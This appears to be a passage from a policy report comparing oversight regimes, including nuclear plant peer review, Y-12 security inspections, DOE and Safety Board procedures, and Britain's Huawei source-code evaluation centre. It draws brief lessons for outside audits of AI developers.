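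In August 1992 the full court voted seven to four to keep the reports secret. ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a summary in a law reporter, describes them as comprehensive safety reports compiled from candid comments and evaluations by plant employees. Under the D.C. Circuit's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), commercial information that a company gives the government voluntarily is confidential if the company would not customarily release it to the public. The majority chose this simpler rule over asking whether the employees would say less if the reports became public.

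The ruling is therefore weak evidence for the candour argument. If an author usually keeps such reports private, the rule protects them equally whether or not they are frank. The four dissenters objected that the majority had departed from precedent and from the Act's main purpose of disclosure, and had failed to consider the character of the information.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 1993, as the Justice Department recorded. In 2019, the Court's ruling in a different case made it easier for other companies to defend secrecy too. Crowell's *DOJ Issues FOIA Exemption 4 Guidance Following Argus Leader* explains that courts had previously required proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that test and asked only whether the information was confidential, which depends at least partly on whether the company customarily keeps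 it private.

Confidential reports can also replace public ones. GAO found that, about a dozen times in two years, the NRC had not issued a public notice about a problem because INPO had already warned the industry, which left people living near the plants without a warning.

Some of INPO's confidential plant evaluations have become public. The NRC (2020) lists evaluations of the Hatch and Browns Ferry plants from 1982 and 1983 in its public library, among documents it released in response to a request about INPO. The institute was only a few years old when these were written, so they cannot show whether later reviewers became franker in their confidential reports.

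### Davis-Besse

On 5 March 2002, maintenance workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from the plant's cooling water had leaked through cracked tubes and eaten away the steel. The hole did not cause an accident, but the NRC's *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident* calls it the near-failure of one of the three barriers between the fuel and the environment. GAO described it as the most serious safety issue at an American commercial reactor since Three Mile Island.

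Staff at the plant had seen many warning signs. In 1999 they had to clean the air coolers in the reactor building nine times, after several years in which the coolers had needed no cleaning. The deposits were reddish-brown, and the owner, FirstEnergy, assumed that the coolers themselves were rusting. According to Nuclear Engineering International, FirstEnergy later acknowledged that it had recognised each problem but not what the problems meant together.

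Outside reviewers did no better. According to GAO, NRC inspectors had seen signs of leakage and corrosion without recognising their importance. The NRC also considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected less and asked fewer questions. It even let the plant delay the shutdown for the inspection that would have revealed the damage.

A lessons-learned task force concluded that the corrosion had been preventable. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* records that it blamed the owner for paying too little attention to safety and the NRC for failing to connect the information it had. The task force also found that the regulator, the owner and the nuclear industry had failed to follow up on experience at other plants. Two similar cases had occurred in 1987. Spreading such lessons was one of INPO's main jobs, so this criticism also applies to the peer review system, although the task force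 did not single INPO out.

The NRC worked largely in the open and also missed the hole at Davis-Besse, so the case does not prove that secrecy caused the failure. It is still evidence against the idea that reviewers mostly lack candid answers. Even without a confession, an experienced engineer from another plant could have wondered why the coolers needed cleaning nine times in a year. A franker interview would have helped only if the interviewer had connected the answer with the reactor lid.

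The best test of the argument would be what INPO's evaluators had told the plant beforehand. If they had praised it, confidential access had not helped them see the danger, and if they had warned it, the company had resisted the peer pressure that is supposed to replace publicity. They may also have examined other parts of the plant and judged those correctly. INPO keeps its plant reports private, so residents of Ohio could not look up the evaluation to settle the matter.

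They could look up how the regulator had failed. The NRC fined FirstEnergy more than $5 million and kept extra oversight in place until the company had dealt with the underlying problems in its organisation. The NRC also trained its inspectors to detect leaks and corrosion, and revised its reviews of safety culture so that it would notice sooner when an operator stopped putting safety first.

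## Security oversight at US nuclear weapons sites

In the early hours of 28 July 2012, three protesters cut through three fences at the Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee and reached the building that stores most of America's highly enriched uranium, which is used in nuclear weapons. Oak Ridge Today (2012) named them as Greg Boertje-Obed, Megan Rice and Michael Walli. Rice was an 82-year-old nun. They defaced the building and beat on its outer wall with a hammer. According to the watchdog group POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, they also sang and chanted until a single guard arrived 20 minutes later.

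Y-12 belongs to the US Department of Energy (DOE). The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an agency within the department, oversees the site and hires companies to run it. In 2012, B&W ran the plant, including its alarms and cameras, and WSI supplied the guards. Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security that year and had a reputation as one of the most secure sites in the country.

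The Department of Energy's inspector general investigates the department independently of its managers. The inspector general's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012), published a month after the break-in, described "multiple system failures on several levels".

### Alarms, cameras and guards

The alarms went off, but the guards responded badly. An officer inside the building checked the area with a camera that could turn and zoom. The rules barred such cameras for this purpose unless staff had locked them in position, because an intruder can see which way a moving camera is pointing. The camera picked up the trespassers as they broke through the barriers, but the officer didn't notice them. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Guards who heard hammering assumed it came from maintenance workers, who they said often arrived at night without warning.

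The first guard to reach the scene stayed in his vehicle to take a phone call from a supervisor. He noticed the trespassers only when they walked up and surrendered. He did not draw his weapon or secure the area, and he let them take things out of their backpacks until a supervisor arrived and took control.

False alarms were routine at the site, according to POGO. A senior NNSA security official told the inspector general that the false alarms may have helped make the guards complacent. The guards also could not easily check whether an alarm was real, because a fixed camera covering the place where the protesters got in had been out of service for about six months.

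The department required repairs to critical equipment to begin within 24 hours. The Pantex weapons plant in Texas classed its cameras as critical, but Y-12 did not, so staff there could postpone repairs. A senior contractor official at Y-12 said the site allowed 5 to 10 days for critical repairs, then conceded that this was a goal rather than a requirement. In routine tests, staff checked only that a device was sending a signal. The inspector general concluded that one feature, which had been broken for an unknown length of time, would probably have revealed the trespassers as soon as they entered the security zone if it had been working.

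When a device failed, the site could use a compensatory measure, such as sending a guard to check the area whenever an alarm went off there. This is reasonable for a few days, but at Y-12 it became a reason to leave equipment unrepaired. One federal official said that cost could make such measures permanent.

Contractor and federal officials received a daily list of faulty equipment but did not work out what the faults meant in combination. As an invented example, suppose an intruder has a 10% chance of getting past each of three independent protections: a sensor, a camera and a patrol.

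chance of getting past all three = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

If the camera breaks, the intruder's chance of success rises to 1 in 100. If the guards have also stopped believing the sensor, it rises to 1 in 10. Each fault looks minor on a daily list, but together they make the intruder 100 times more likely to succeed. The owner of the Davis-Besse reactor had made a similar mistake with its warning signs.

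### Good ratings from one source

Since at least 2010, official reports had indicated that Y-12's physical security was working as intended. The contractors assessed themselves, and NNSA's site office used their results in quarterly reports to headquarters. NNSA then analysed these reports and gave the contractors high ratings. Headquarters therefore had three favourable assessments, all of which depended on what the contractors had said about themselves. Senior NNSA officials told the inspector general that, before the break-in, they had considered Y-12 one of the better-performing sites.

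In its comments on the inspector general's draft, NNSA also cited some independent evidence. The department's own inspectors, the Office of Health, Safety and Security, had examined Y-12 in May 2012 and found a high probability of detecting intruders. The inspector general did not dispute this, but replied that the inspectors had reviewed only the alarm system. Their finding held up on the night of the break-in, when the alarms detected the protesters, but the review was too narrow to show whether anyone would respond.

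Federal officials at the site knew about the repair backlog but said they could not make the contractor clear it. Under NNSA's system of contractor governance, they said, they could no longer intervene if the contractor had identified a fault and put a compensatory measure in place. One said that superiors had told officials to evaluate only whether the mission got done, not how contractors did their work, an approach inspectors later called "eyes on, hands off".

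Such a system has some merit, because a contractor knows its equipment better than a federal official does, and a company that needs approval for every repair can blame the government when something fails. But the official then has to know that the contractor's reports are accurate, and at Y-12 nobody was checking them well enough. Repairs also needed checking, since one camera that staff had fixed after the break-in failed again within days. The inspector general recommended that NNSA evaluate the quality and completeness of what contractors told it, periodically review their security in depth, and verify that all critical equipment at Y-12 was working. NNSA agreed to all eight recommendations.

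### The leaked test

After the break-in, the department sent its inspectors back for a much wider examination that included a written test of the guards' knowledge. At about 11 p.m. on 29 August, the date of the inspector general's report, an inspector found a copy of the next day's test in the patrol vehicle of the WSI official escorting him.

The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) traced how a security test reached the guards who were due to take it. The inspectors had emailed the test to B&W and to NNSA's local office to check that the questions suited the site. The federal security official there said it was not his role to comment. B&W forwarded the test to a manager at WSI, the guards' employer. He passed it to two officers, one of whom sent it to the shift captains as study material. Some captains sent it on, and copies with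 the answers reached many captains, lieutenants and guards.

The officer who emailed the questions to the captains wrote that it "would not be a good idea" for a guard to have them in hand during an audit. When WSI later had to explain itself to B&W, its file contained two versions of this email, one without the warning. The officer said he had considered altering the email because people might misread it, decided against it, and then printed the altered version by mistake. WSI dismissed him. Its staff all denied any intent to cheat. The inspector general found no direct evidence against them but doubted their testimony.

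In 2004 the inspector general had already confirmed that two Y-12 guards improperly saw computer simulations of four scenarios used in a performance test. The inspector general had also received information about improper conduct in tests at Oak Ridge going back to the mid-1980s. A senior B&W official said he had shared inspection materials with guard managers at another high-security site. Good scores in earlier tests were therefore weak evidence that the guards at Y-12 were well prepared, and there was reason to doubt scores from other sites too.

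Inspectors cannot keep every test secret from the site. If they stage a mock attack on armed guards, someone there must know that it is an exercise, or the guards may shoot. The department calls these people trusted agents, and they help to prepare the test but must not reveal it. A written test involves no such danger, and the inspector general wanted knowledgeable federal officials, not the contractor, to check the questions. But federal officials at many sites didn't know enough about security to do so.

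The right of reply had some influence on this report. NNSA blamed a contractor official's abuse of the trusted-agent arrangement and asked the inspector general to revise a recommendation about its governance system. He refused, explained why and attached NNSA's comments in full. *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test* reported that the inspectors' office objected to another recommendation in the draft, apparently because it thought the cost would outweigh the benefit. The inspector general agreed to remove that recommendation and disclosed the change.

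### How the department inspects itself

The US Department of Energy (DOE) calls itself a "self-regulating agency". It owns the nuclear weapons sites, writes most of their rules and employs the inspectors. The inspectors now work for its Office of Enterprise Assessments, which has no part in running the sites. DOE Order 227.1B, *Independent Oversight Program* (2026), sets the inspectors' current rules. The deputy secretary signed it on 5 August 2026, and it replaced Order 227.1A (2015), which had the same title.

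Managers must give the inspectors access to facilities, staff and documents on request. The department writes the same duty into its contracts with the companies that run the sites, so the inspectors don't have to rely on goodwill the way the Baker panel did at BP. The inspectors must request only the documents that the agreed scope requires. They announce most inspections, but may test defences without warning if they have consulted trusted agents. Both orders list written knowledge tests among those that trusted agents must protect. The rules in 2012 didn't mention written tests, and a B&W official cited that gap in his defence.

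At the end of a visit, the team leader tells managers what the inspectors have seen. Managers then check the draft report for factual accuracy, and contractors can comment through the department's local office. For a major inspection, the senior official responsible for the site may write a response, which the inspectors print in an appendix. If the two sides cannot agree on the facts or the findings, the dispute can go to the deputy secretary, who outranks both sides but also shares responsibility for the sites' work, so the inspectors do not have the final say on their own report.

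The department uses the word "finding" more narrowly than most auditors do.

| Term in the order | Meaning | What managers must do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | A deficiency that could harm people, the environment, the department's mission or national security if nobody corrects it | Correct it promptly and track the work to completion |
| Deficiency | A failure to meet a requirement or performance standard | Deal with it through the site's usual system for managing problems |
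| Opportunity for improvement | A suggestion that may help managers improve a programme | Consider it |
| Recommendation | Advice to senior managers based on the results as a whole | Consider it |

A major vulnerability is a weakness that could let an attacker seriously damage national security. Inspectors who discover one must tell the responsible manager as soon as possible and put it in writing within 24 hours, without waiting for the final report. The manager must reduce the risk and report to a senior official within five working days.

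The Office of Enterprise Assessments posts the title and date of every final report, and the full text if it contains no classified or otherwise controlled information. Outsiders can therefore learn that an inspection took place even when its results are secret, as they can with the IAEA's IPPAS missions.

### Who confirms a repair

Until August 2026, Order 227.1A required the inspectors to follow up on selected findings. They had to review whether repairs were timely and adequate, verify that they worked and "confirm closure". Managers had to produce a corrective action plan for each finding, and the inspectors could review any of the plans.

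The new order drops the duty to verify repairs. Managers approve their own corrective action plans and track them to completion, and inspectors may comment on a plan only if the manager asks. Managers used to have to give inspectors information on repairs from any earlier inspection, but now must do so only for major vulnerabilities and imminent dangers. The head of the inspection office must still alert a senior official when a site has not resolved a finding properly or on time, but has fewer ways to learn of these failures.

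The order also forbids the inspectors to duplicate work covered by a contractor's own assurance system. They may not repeat an assessment that a site has done in the past 12 months or plans to do in the next 12. The department's reason is the burden on sites, which several outside bodies already review. Time spent preparing for inspectors leaves a plant less time to fix what they found. But the contractors' own assessments were the weak point at Y-12 in 2012. The inspectors still evaluate the contractors' assurance systems and may look into "material concerns" about whether an earlier assessment was adequate. At Y-12, though, the contractors' reports were favourable, so the inspectors would have needed some other reason for concern.

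The 2026 order does strengthen the inspectors' position in one way, by having their office report directly to the Office of the Secretary. Since an amendment in January, it had reported to the department's Office of Management. Meanwhile, the federal workforce at NNSA, whose managers have to see repairs through, fell from 1,991 to 1,755 between early fiscal 2025 and the second quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Defense Daily, although those figures cover every kind of job.

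The inspector general can still check repairs. In 2022 his office audited the department's response to earlier findings (DOE Office of Inspector General, *Corrective Actions on the Office of Enterprise Assessments Findings and Deficiencies*, 2022). But an occasional audit is a weaker safeguard than a standing duty to confirm that repairs are complete, because managers can't expect anyone to check a particular repair.

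In September 1998 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board criticised how the Department of Energy handled safety problems that the department's own inspectors had found, including how it tracked, reported and verified corrections. The department accepted the board's recommendation that November and acknowledged that it needed a clearer and more systematic process.

### The Safety Board's deadlines

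Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to advise the Secretary of Energy on protecting public health and safety at defence nuclear sites. The Board deals with hazards such as fires and releases of radioactive material, while other bodies oversee physical security such as guards and fences. It cannot order repairs or impose fines, but the law requires the Secretary to respond publicly to its recommendations.

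The U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023) contains the time limits, which Congress last amended in 2013.

| Step | Time limit | Extension |
|---|---|---|
| The Secretary may comment on a draft recommendation | 30 days | If the Board agrees |
| The Secretary accepts or rejects the final version, in whole or part, and publishes the response | 45 days after the Board publishes the recommendation | Up to 45 days, if the Board agrees |
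| The Board reaffirms or revises a recommendation that the Secretary has rejected | None | |
| The Secretary publishes a final decision with reasons and reports it to Congress | 30 days after the Board's notice | None |
| The Secretary sends the Board an implementation plan for whatever he or she has accepted | 90 days after publishing the final decision | 45 days, with reasons to the Board and Congress |
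| The department completes the plan | One year after sending it | The Secretary must explain the delay to Congress |

If the Secretary first rejects a recommendation and later accepts it, the periods for the response, the final decision and the plan total 165 days (45 + 30 + 90), or 255 with both extensions, plus the time the Board takes to reconsider. A Secretary who finds an accepted recommendation impracticable because of its cost, or because it would interfere with required weapons production, must report this to the President and Congress. If the Board considers a threat to the public imminent or severe, the President decides instead of the Secretary.

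The Board also has a legal right to "prompt and unfettered access" to sites, staff and information. Congress strengthened that wording in 2019, after a 2018 department order limited what the Board could see. GAO found that some of those limits had no basis in law, according to HSToday's *DOE and Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Should Together Strengthen Oversight*. The department replaced the order in June 2020.

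### Refusing in public

Recommendation 2010-1 went through the whole procedure for a rejection. It concerned the safety analyses that the Department of Energy uses to decide whether a site adequately protects workers and the public. The Board reaffirmed it on 27 April 2011, a step the law requires only when the Secretary has rejected at least part of a recommendation. The Secretary then had to publish a final decision with reasons, and the department released it that June as *DOE Final Decision in Response to Recommendation 2010–1* (2011).

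The department eventually accepted Recommendation 2020-1, on its nuclear safety requirements, after a similar dispute. The Department of Energy (2021) sent Congress its final decision in October 2021 under the clause for rejected recommendations, so it had initially rejected at least part of the advice. In a letter of 27 June 2022, the Department of Energy (2022) told the Board that it had accepted the recommendation on 8 September 2021, and enclosed its implementation plan, 292 days after the acceptance. The law allows at most 135 days, even with an extension, but counts from publication of the final decision, so the delay by that count was probably shorter than 292 days.

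Under the Board's procedure, a Secretary who rejects its advice has to publish one explanation, whereas in private he could give no reason or give different reasons to different people. Engineers outside the department can test the explanation, and the congressional committees that control its budget receive it in writing. The Secretary knows when he decides that, if an accident follows, he cannot claim that nobody had warned the department. Publication can also protect a Secretary who is right to refuse, because some safety measures cost more than they are worth and readers can judge his argument for themselves.

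Accepting a recommendation can be an easier way to avoid the work than refusing it. In 2014, after a truck fire and a release of radioactive material at a waste site in New Mexico, the Board recommended better emergency preparation across the weapons complex. Jacobson and Fletcher reported in *DOE Accepts DNFSB Recommendation on Emergency Response, But Implementation Will Take Longer* (2014) that the department accepted but immediately warned that it would need more than a year. The department's plan promised an update every six months and allowed some tasks to run until late 2017, according to ExchangeMonitor. By February 2017 the Board's chairman was asking for an update that ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB Wants Update on DOE Emergency Preparedness at Nuke Sites* (2017) called long overdue. The department had less to explain in public than if it had refused, although its plan gave the Board deadlines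 to hold it to.

The deadlines don't apply when the Board raises a concern by letter instead of making a formal recommendation. In 2024 it wrote to the Secretary about geological faults running through an underground laboratory in Nevada, where scientists combine nuclear material with high explosives. In December of that year, the department replied that NNSA was developing plans to investigate. In 2026 the Board said nobody had yet taken substantive action, as Nuclear Power Daily's *Safety panel flags seismic risks at Nevada nuclear weapons lab* (2026) reported.

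This procedure would be harder to apply to security, because publishing a refusal to replace a broken camera would show intruders where to go. The Board's statute partly addresses this by exempting classified information from publication while still requiring the Secretary to report a refusal to Congress, so lawmakers can examine reasons that the public cannot see. No equivalent procedure applies to recommendations from the department's security inspectors. A senior official who disagrees with one can respond in the report's appendix, but may also ignore the recommendation without giving a reason.

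## The British inspection of Huawei's source code

Unlike the US Department of Energy, which inspects its own sites, the British government had to negotiate before anyone could inspect the software of Huawei, a Chinese maker of telephone and internet network equipment. Huawei became prominent in Britain in 2004 by winning work on a major upgrade of BT's network, and later sold to Vodafone, O2, Sky and others. An attacker who knew of a weakness in its equipment might be able to read users' traffic or disable part of a network.

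Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement with the British government. Huawei owned and funded the centre, but the centre's first duty was to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Its staff examined Huawei's source code and looked for weaknesses in the products British operators used. GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) later took over the government's side of the work.

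In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee called for an urgent review of the centre. The National Security Adviser carried it out, judged the centre sufficiently independent and recommended an oversight board with a GCHQ chair. The board started work in 2014. Its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015* (2015) described the risks to national security as "sufficiently mitigated", an assessment the board later had to downgrade.

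### Protecting the code

The centre kept Huawei's code secret by confining the inspectors' main work to a secure building that the company owned. When the centre moved to larger premises in 2018, government security teams checked the new building, and Huawei's headquarters separately approved it to hold all of the company's source code, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019). The staff could not take this work home, and during the Covid restrictions of 2020 they completed 24 product evaluations, down from 42 the year before.

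Members of the oversight board needed written consent from the information's owner to copy or disclose anything they learned. Executives from BT and Vodafone sat on the board, and under its rules they had to withdraw from any discussion that might give them a commercial advantage.

Every permanent employee of the centre needed Developed Vetting, the clearance that members of the intelligence services must hold. Recruits worked under escort until they were cleared, typically for six months. Hiring was difficult because the centre needed British nationals with rare skills who were willing to undergo this vetting and work in Banbury. Some recruits resigned when they had to complete the security questionnaire. The centre had 25 staff in 2014 and 38 at the end of 2018. Huawei had 170,000 employees in 2015, according to the board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board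 Annual Report 2016* (2016).

### Paid by Huawei, cleared by the state

Huawei paid the inspectors, as AI developers may pay their auditors, but the government influenced who worked there and what they examined. Staff needed a security clearance sponsored by GCHQ to keep their jobs, and each year the NCSC approved the list of products to examine. GCHQ led the hiring of the three most senior managers, although Huawei had to agree to each choice. Andy Hopkins, managing director until 2015, had spent 40 years at GCHQ. Two GCHQ officials and one Huawei executive interviewed the candidates to succeed him.

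From 2012 the centre sent its findings to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time, so the company could not soften a report before the government saw it. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* disclosed one exception. In 2019 the inspectors found a vulnerability of national significance, and Huawei received the full details later than usual so that the British side could limit the danger first.

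Each year the accountancy firm Ernst & Young tested whether the centre operated independently of Huawei's headquarters. The government paid for this audit, but the Huawei executive who served as the board's deputy chair had to agree to the choice of auditor. The accountants checked six areas in which Huawei could have applied pressure: the centre's budget, staffing, purchasing, choice of products to examine, and reports, and the cooperation it received from the rest of the company.

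The auditors found only minor concerns. In the first audit, they discovered that Huawei's British management set the inspectors' annual bonuses and told the centre's managers only afterwards. An inspector could reasonably have wondered whether a harsh report would reduce their bonus. The remedy only gave the centre's managers a chance to review the final amounts. In 2019, three reports reached Huawei before the NCSC or the operators had formally received them. All three concerned low-impact issues, and the centre's reporting system now blocks such early releases.

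Huawei was also sometimes late in giving the inspectors what they needed. It had 12 weeks to deliver hardware and 30 days to deliver source code. In 2019 it missed the deadline for 5 of 30 hardware requests and 3 of 27 software requests, and one late software delivery held up a review. In 2020 it was late with 6 of 9 hardware requests. The board was satisfied that the 2020 delays had not reduced the centre's effectiveness, but they are still worth recording because a company can weaken a promise of access by being slow.

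The board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) showed that the centre also depended on Huawei in a more basic way. The managing director controlled the centre's money, hiring and purchasing under a letter of authority that only Huawei could issue, so the inspectors' independence depended partly on the company they were inspecting. The letter expired in December 2020, and Huawei renewed it late.

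Ernst & Young did not examine the inspectors' competence, the quality of their tests, or who had access to the building or its computers. The NCSC reviewed the staff's competence separately and repeatedly called their expertise world-class. A clean result from Ernst & Young therefore meant that Huawei's headquarters was not controlling the centre, but it did not mean that the inspections were adequate.

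The board's own reports are better evidence of independence. Government officials held most of the seats, but the original members included three Huawei representatives, among them the centre's managing director. The board worked by consensus, and GCHQ could settle any disagreement. Huawei's representatives could therefore dispute a criticism before publication but not block it, and they joined the rest of the board in approving some severe reports about their company.

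As with the Baker panel, readers cannot see which changes the company, Huawei, requested. In 2019 the board promised to consider Huawei's objections that some matters were commercially sensitive or irrelevant to British security, as long as the board could still report the risks. It also said that the published report contained its full analysis, with no confidential annex.

### Matching the code to the equipment

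A program called a compiler translates source code into a binary, the machine instructions that network equipment runs. Source code is much easier for a person to read than the binary. But if the source code in Banbury did not produce the binary in British networks, even a careful inspector could miss a fault or a deliberate back door in the equipment.

The inspectors' solution was to build a product themselves from the source code, using the same tools and settings, and compare the result with the version that Huawei had released in China. The two binaries could differ only in ways that the inspectors could explain, such as a date recorded during the build. The board called such a match "binary equivalence". The test shows only that the inspectors have read the code from which the released product was built, so a badly written product can still pass.

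The centre first tried the test in 2011 but could not complete it, because Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the source code for the features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and delivered it during 2017. Every new package contained more code than the inspectors had received before, so they had apparently been working from incomplete code when the board gave its favourable verdict in 2015.

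Even with the full code, the inspectors could not reliably reproduce Huawei's products. Huawei's build machines contained leftover files from earlier work, and some of its tools could turn the same source into different binaries. Components with the same version number sometimes differed significantly. The centre had described many of these problems in 2016, but Huawei used its right of reply to reject the findings, which probably delayed the repair. Later work showed that the centre had been right and that the problems affected products across the company.

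The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018) said that one product had a repeatable build and that the board expected the rest to follow by mid-2020. A year later, no operator had been able to install that version of the product, because it depended on versions of other components that British networks could not provide. By the end of 2019, the centre had confirmed for eight builds that the source code matched the released software. Huawei promised that from December 2020 it would provide this match for every official release of network products sold in Britain. The NCSC still doubted that this would last, because Huawei was treating each match as a special project for Britain, whereas a well-run build process would produce one routinely.

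An outside assessor of an AI developer has the same problem, because the model it tests may not be the one customers use. The company could change the weights, system prompt or safety filters after the test. Unless the assessor can confirm that the two match, the results apply only to the version tested.

### Old code and disguised commands

The centre compared two versions of the software for Huawei's 4G base stations, which connect phones to the network by radio. Huawei had intended the later version to include all its improvements. Among other things, the inspectors examined the software's use of OpenSSL, a free and widely used library of encryption code. Because this code often handles data from untrusted sources, engineers need to update it promptly when somebody finds a flaw. The inspectors found hundreds of copies of it, which are harder to keep updated than a single copy.

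| OpenSSL code in the base station software | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Full copies | 70, from 4 releases | 6, from 2 releases |
| Partial copies | 304, from 14 releases | 17, from 3 releases |
| Fragments | From 10 releases | From 10 releases |

Full and partial copies together fell 94%, from 374 to 23. But the later version still appeared to contain code with 10 publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006. An attacker may need only one flaw, so the count of copies made the improvement look larger than it was.

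The inspectors also searched for commands that copy data without checking whether it fits the space available. Attackers can exploit such commands to take over a machine, and Huawei's own coding rules prohibited them. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported in 2019 that, on a circuit board that handled outside traffic, more than 600 calls to one family of copying commands were to unsafe versions and more than 5,000 were to safe ones, making about 11% unsafe. The inspectors counted the calls in the binary, which is the code the equipment would run.

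In some places programmers had given an unsafe command the name of a safe one. A reviewer who searched the source code for prohibited names would have missed these commands, and Huawei could have reported progress on its rule without making the product any safer. The board suspected that some developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it".

The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators in 2018, and significantly more in 2019. The NCSC attributed the increase to better inspection and some especially poor components, and did not think Huawei's products had got worse. It believed that poor engineering, not the Chinese state, had caused the defects, which many different attackers could exploit.

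### The two-billion-dollar promise

In September 2018 the board asked Huawei for a plan to repair only the base station software. The document Huawei delivered in October mostly described how its processes were supposed to work. The company got another four weeks and then gave a presentation that showed no substantive progress.

Huawei accepted the criticism of its engineering and promised to spend $2 billion over five years improving it across the company. The board called this "a proposed initial budget for as yet unspecified activities". It pointed out that Huawei had made strongly worded commitments since 2012 without any discernible improvement. It therefore wanted to see better code in several versions of several products, because one good build could be an exception.

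Huawei responded publicly in *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report*. It said that it took the concerns "very seriously" and that the findings were "vital input" for its programme. It also said that it had drawn up a high-level plan and would keep working with the NCSC and British operators, and it called on the industry, regulators and governments to agree on higher common cybersecurity standards. In its next report, however, the Oversight Board recorded that the NCSC had seen neither a credible plan nor a reasonable allocation of the $2 billion.

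Huawei did better with specific repairs. Many of its circuit boards ran another supplier's old operating system, which would lose mainstream support in 2020. A flaw in one program could expose everything else running on the same copy of that system. The NCSC identified the problem during a visit to Shenzhen in September 2017, but repairs in the networks did not begin for another 18 months. The figures at the end of 2020 covered all the boards originally affected.

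| Status of the affected circuit boards | Share |
|---|---|
| Updated or replaced by the end of 2019 | 17% |
| Repaired during 2020 | 35% |
| Reached the end of their supported life during 2020 | 23% |
| Still to be repaired | 25% |

Huawei and the operators had therefore repaired or replaced 52%. Counting every item no longer on the list as closed would have given 75%. The HCSEC Oversight Board still called the progress remarkable, because engineers often had to visit equipment scattered around the country during a pandemic.

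Some repairs created new faults. In 2019 the centre discovered critical weaknesses in equipment for fixed-line networks. Huawei patched them on time, but the patch added a command that could switch off other protections in the product. A checker who confirmed only that the patch had arrived would have closed the finding and missed the new weakness. The NCSC had also demanded a complete rewrite of the code behind the original fault, but Huawei initially rewrote only part of it. By the end of 2020 the company had fixed all the vulnerabilities, and the centre had re-examined the rewritten code.

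| Report | Matching source code to product | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | One product built repeatably, but not yet in use | Only limited assurance |
| 2019 | Checks on four products unfinished | Only limited assurance, with no material progress on earlier problems |
| 2020 | Eight builds confirmed | Only limited assurance, with limited progress |
| 2021 | Eight builds met the test during 2020 | Sustained progress on specific repairs, but "no overall improvement" in quality |

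### What limited assurance meant

The board used "limited assurance" to mean that it doubted whether the centre's work would be enough to manage the risks of Huawei's equipment in the long term. It did not mean that British networks had become less safe. The board had doubts because the inspectors could not reliably link the source code to the binaries in use, and because Huawei's methods kept producing new defects.

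The board could offer even limited assurance only because the inspectors now understood the defects in the existing equipment fairly well. In an emergency the NCSC could tell Huawei how to repair that equipment. It was harder to give assurance about new products because Huawei's teams worked in different ways, so a finding about one product might not apply to another. In 2019 the inspectors had to analyse five versions of Huawei's 5G base station software for four operators.

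The NCSC said that finding so many faults was a sign that the system was working. That is a fair claim about detection, and operators could use the findings to protect their networks. But the board had no say over what operators bought, and its terms of reference did not cover Huawei's global improvement programme. Much like BP's monitor, the board could ask for evidence each year and withhold its approval.

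### The decision of 2020

The reports of 2018 and 2019 did not lead the government to exclude Huawei. In January 2020 it advised operators on how to use high-risk suppliers and made the centre's continued work one of the conditions for Huawei. But in July it barred operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after 31 December, as IT World Canada reported, and ordered the company's removal from 5G networks by 2027.

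The government's ban was a response to American sanctions. In May 2020 the United States had tightened its rules on products made abroad, and the NCSC feared that it and the centre could no longer give sufficient assurance about some Huawei products. Huawei had already begun to replace American components because of earlier sanctions, and the inspectors expected the redesigned equipment to take more effort to examine. The oversight board had no input into the decision, and the defects it had reported were not the stated ground for the ban, although the defects and the sanctions both affected how far inspectors could vouch for the equipment.

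The main political objection to Huawei was that Chinese law allegedly obliges companies to work with the country's intelligence agencies. IT World Canada noted that the board also did not address this allegation. Inspectors can find a back door in source code, but they cannot use the code to predict how a company would respond to a future order.

The sanctions showed another drawback of letting the audited company own the auditor. When the United States put Huawei's British subsidiary on a trade blacklist in 2019, the listing also covered the centre, which then had trouble getting some testing tools and equipment. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC agreed to move the centre into a separate company that was not on the list but that Huawei still owned indirectly.

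The government has published no annual report since 2021. Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei*, citing the Telegraph, attributed the decision not to publish to Nadine Dorries, then culture secretary, and said it was unclear whether anyone still produced the reports. Without published reports, outsiders cannot check whether Huawei and the operators repaired the last 25% of the circuit boards, or what the $2 billion programme had achieved by 2023, when it was due to end.

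## The US review of Microsoft's security culture

The US Cyber Safety Review Board examined Microsoft only after hackers linked to the Chinese government had read the email of senior American officials, whereas British inspectors searched Huawei's code for weaknesses before attackers could use them. President Biden had ordered the board's creation in 2021, and it was loosely modeled on the agency that investigates transport accidents.

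The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that the break-in "should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The board published the report on 2 April 2024 (Fortune, 2024).

### Officials and industry experts

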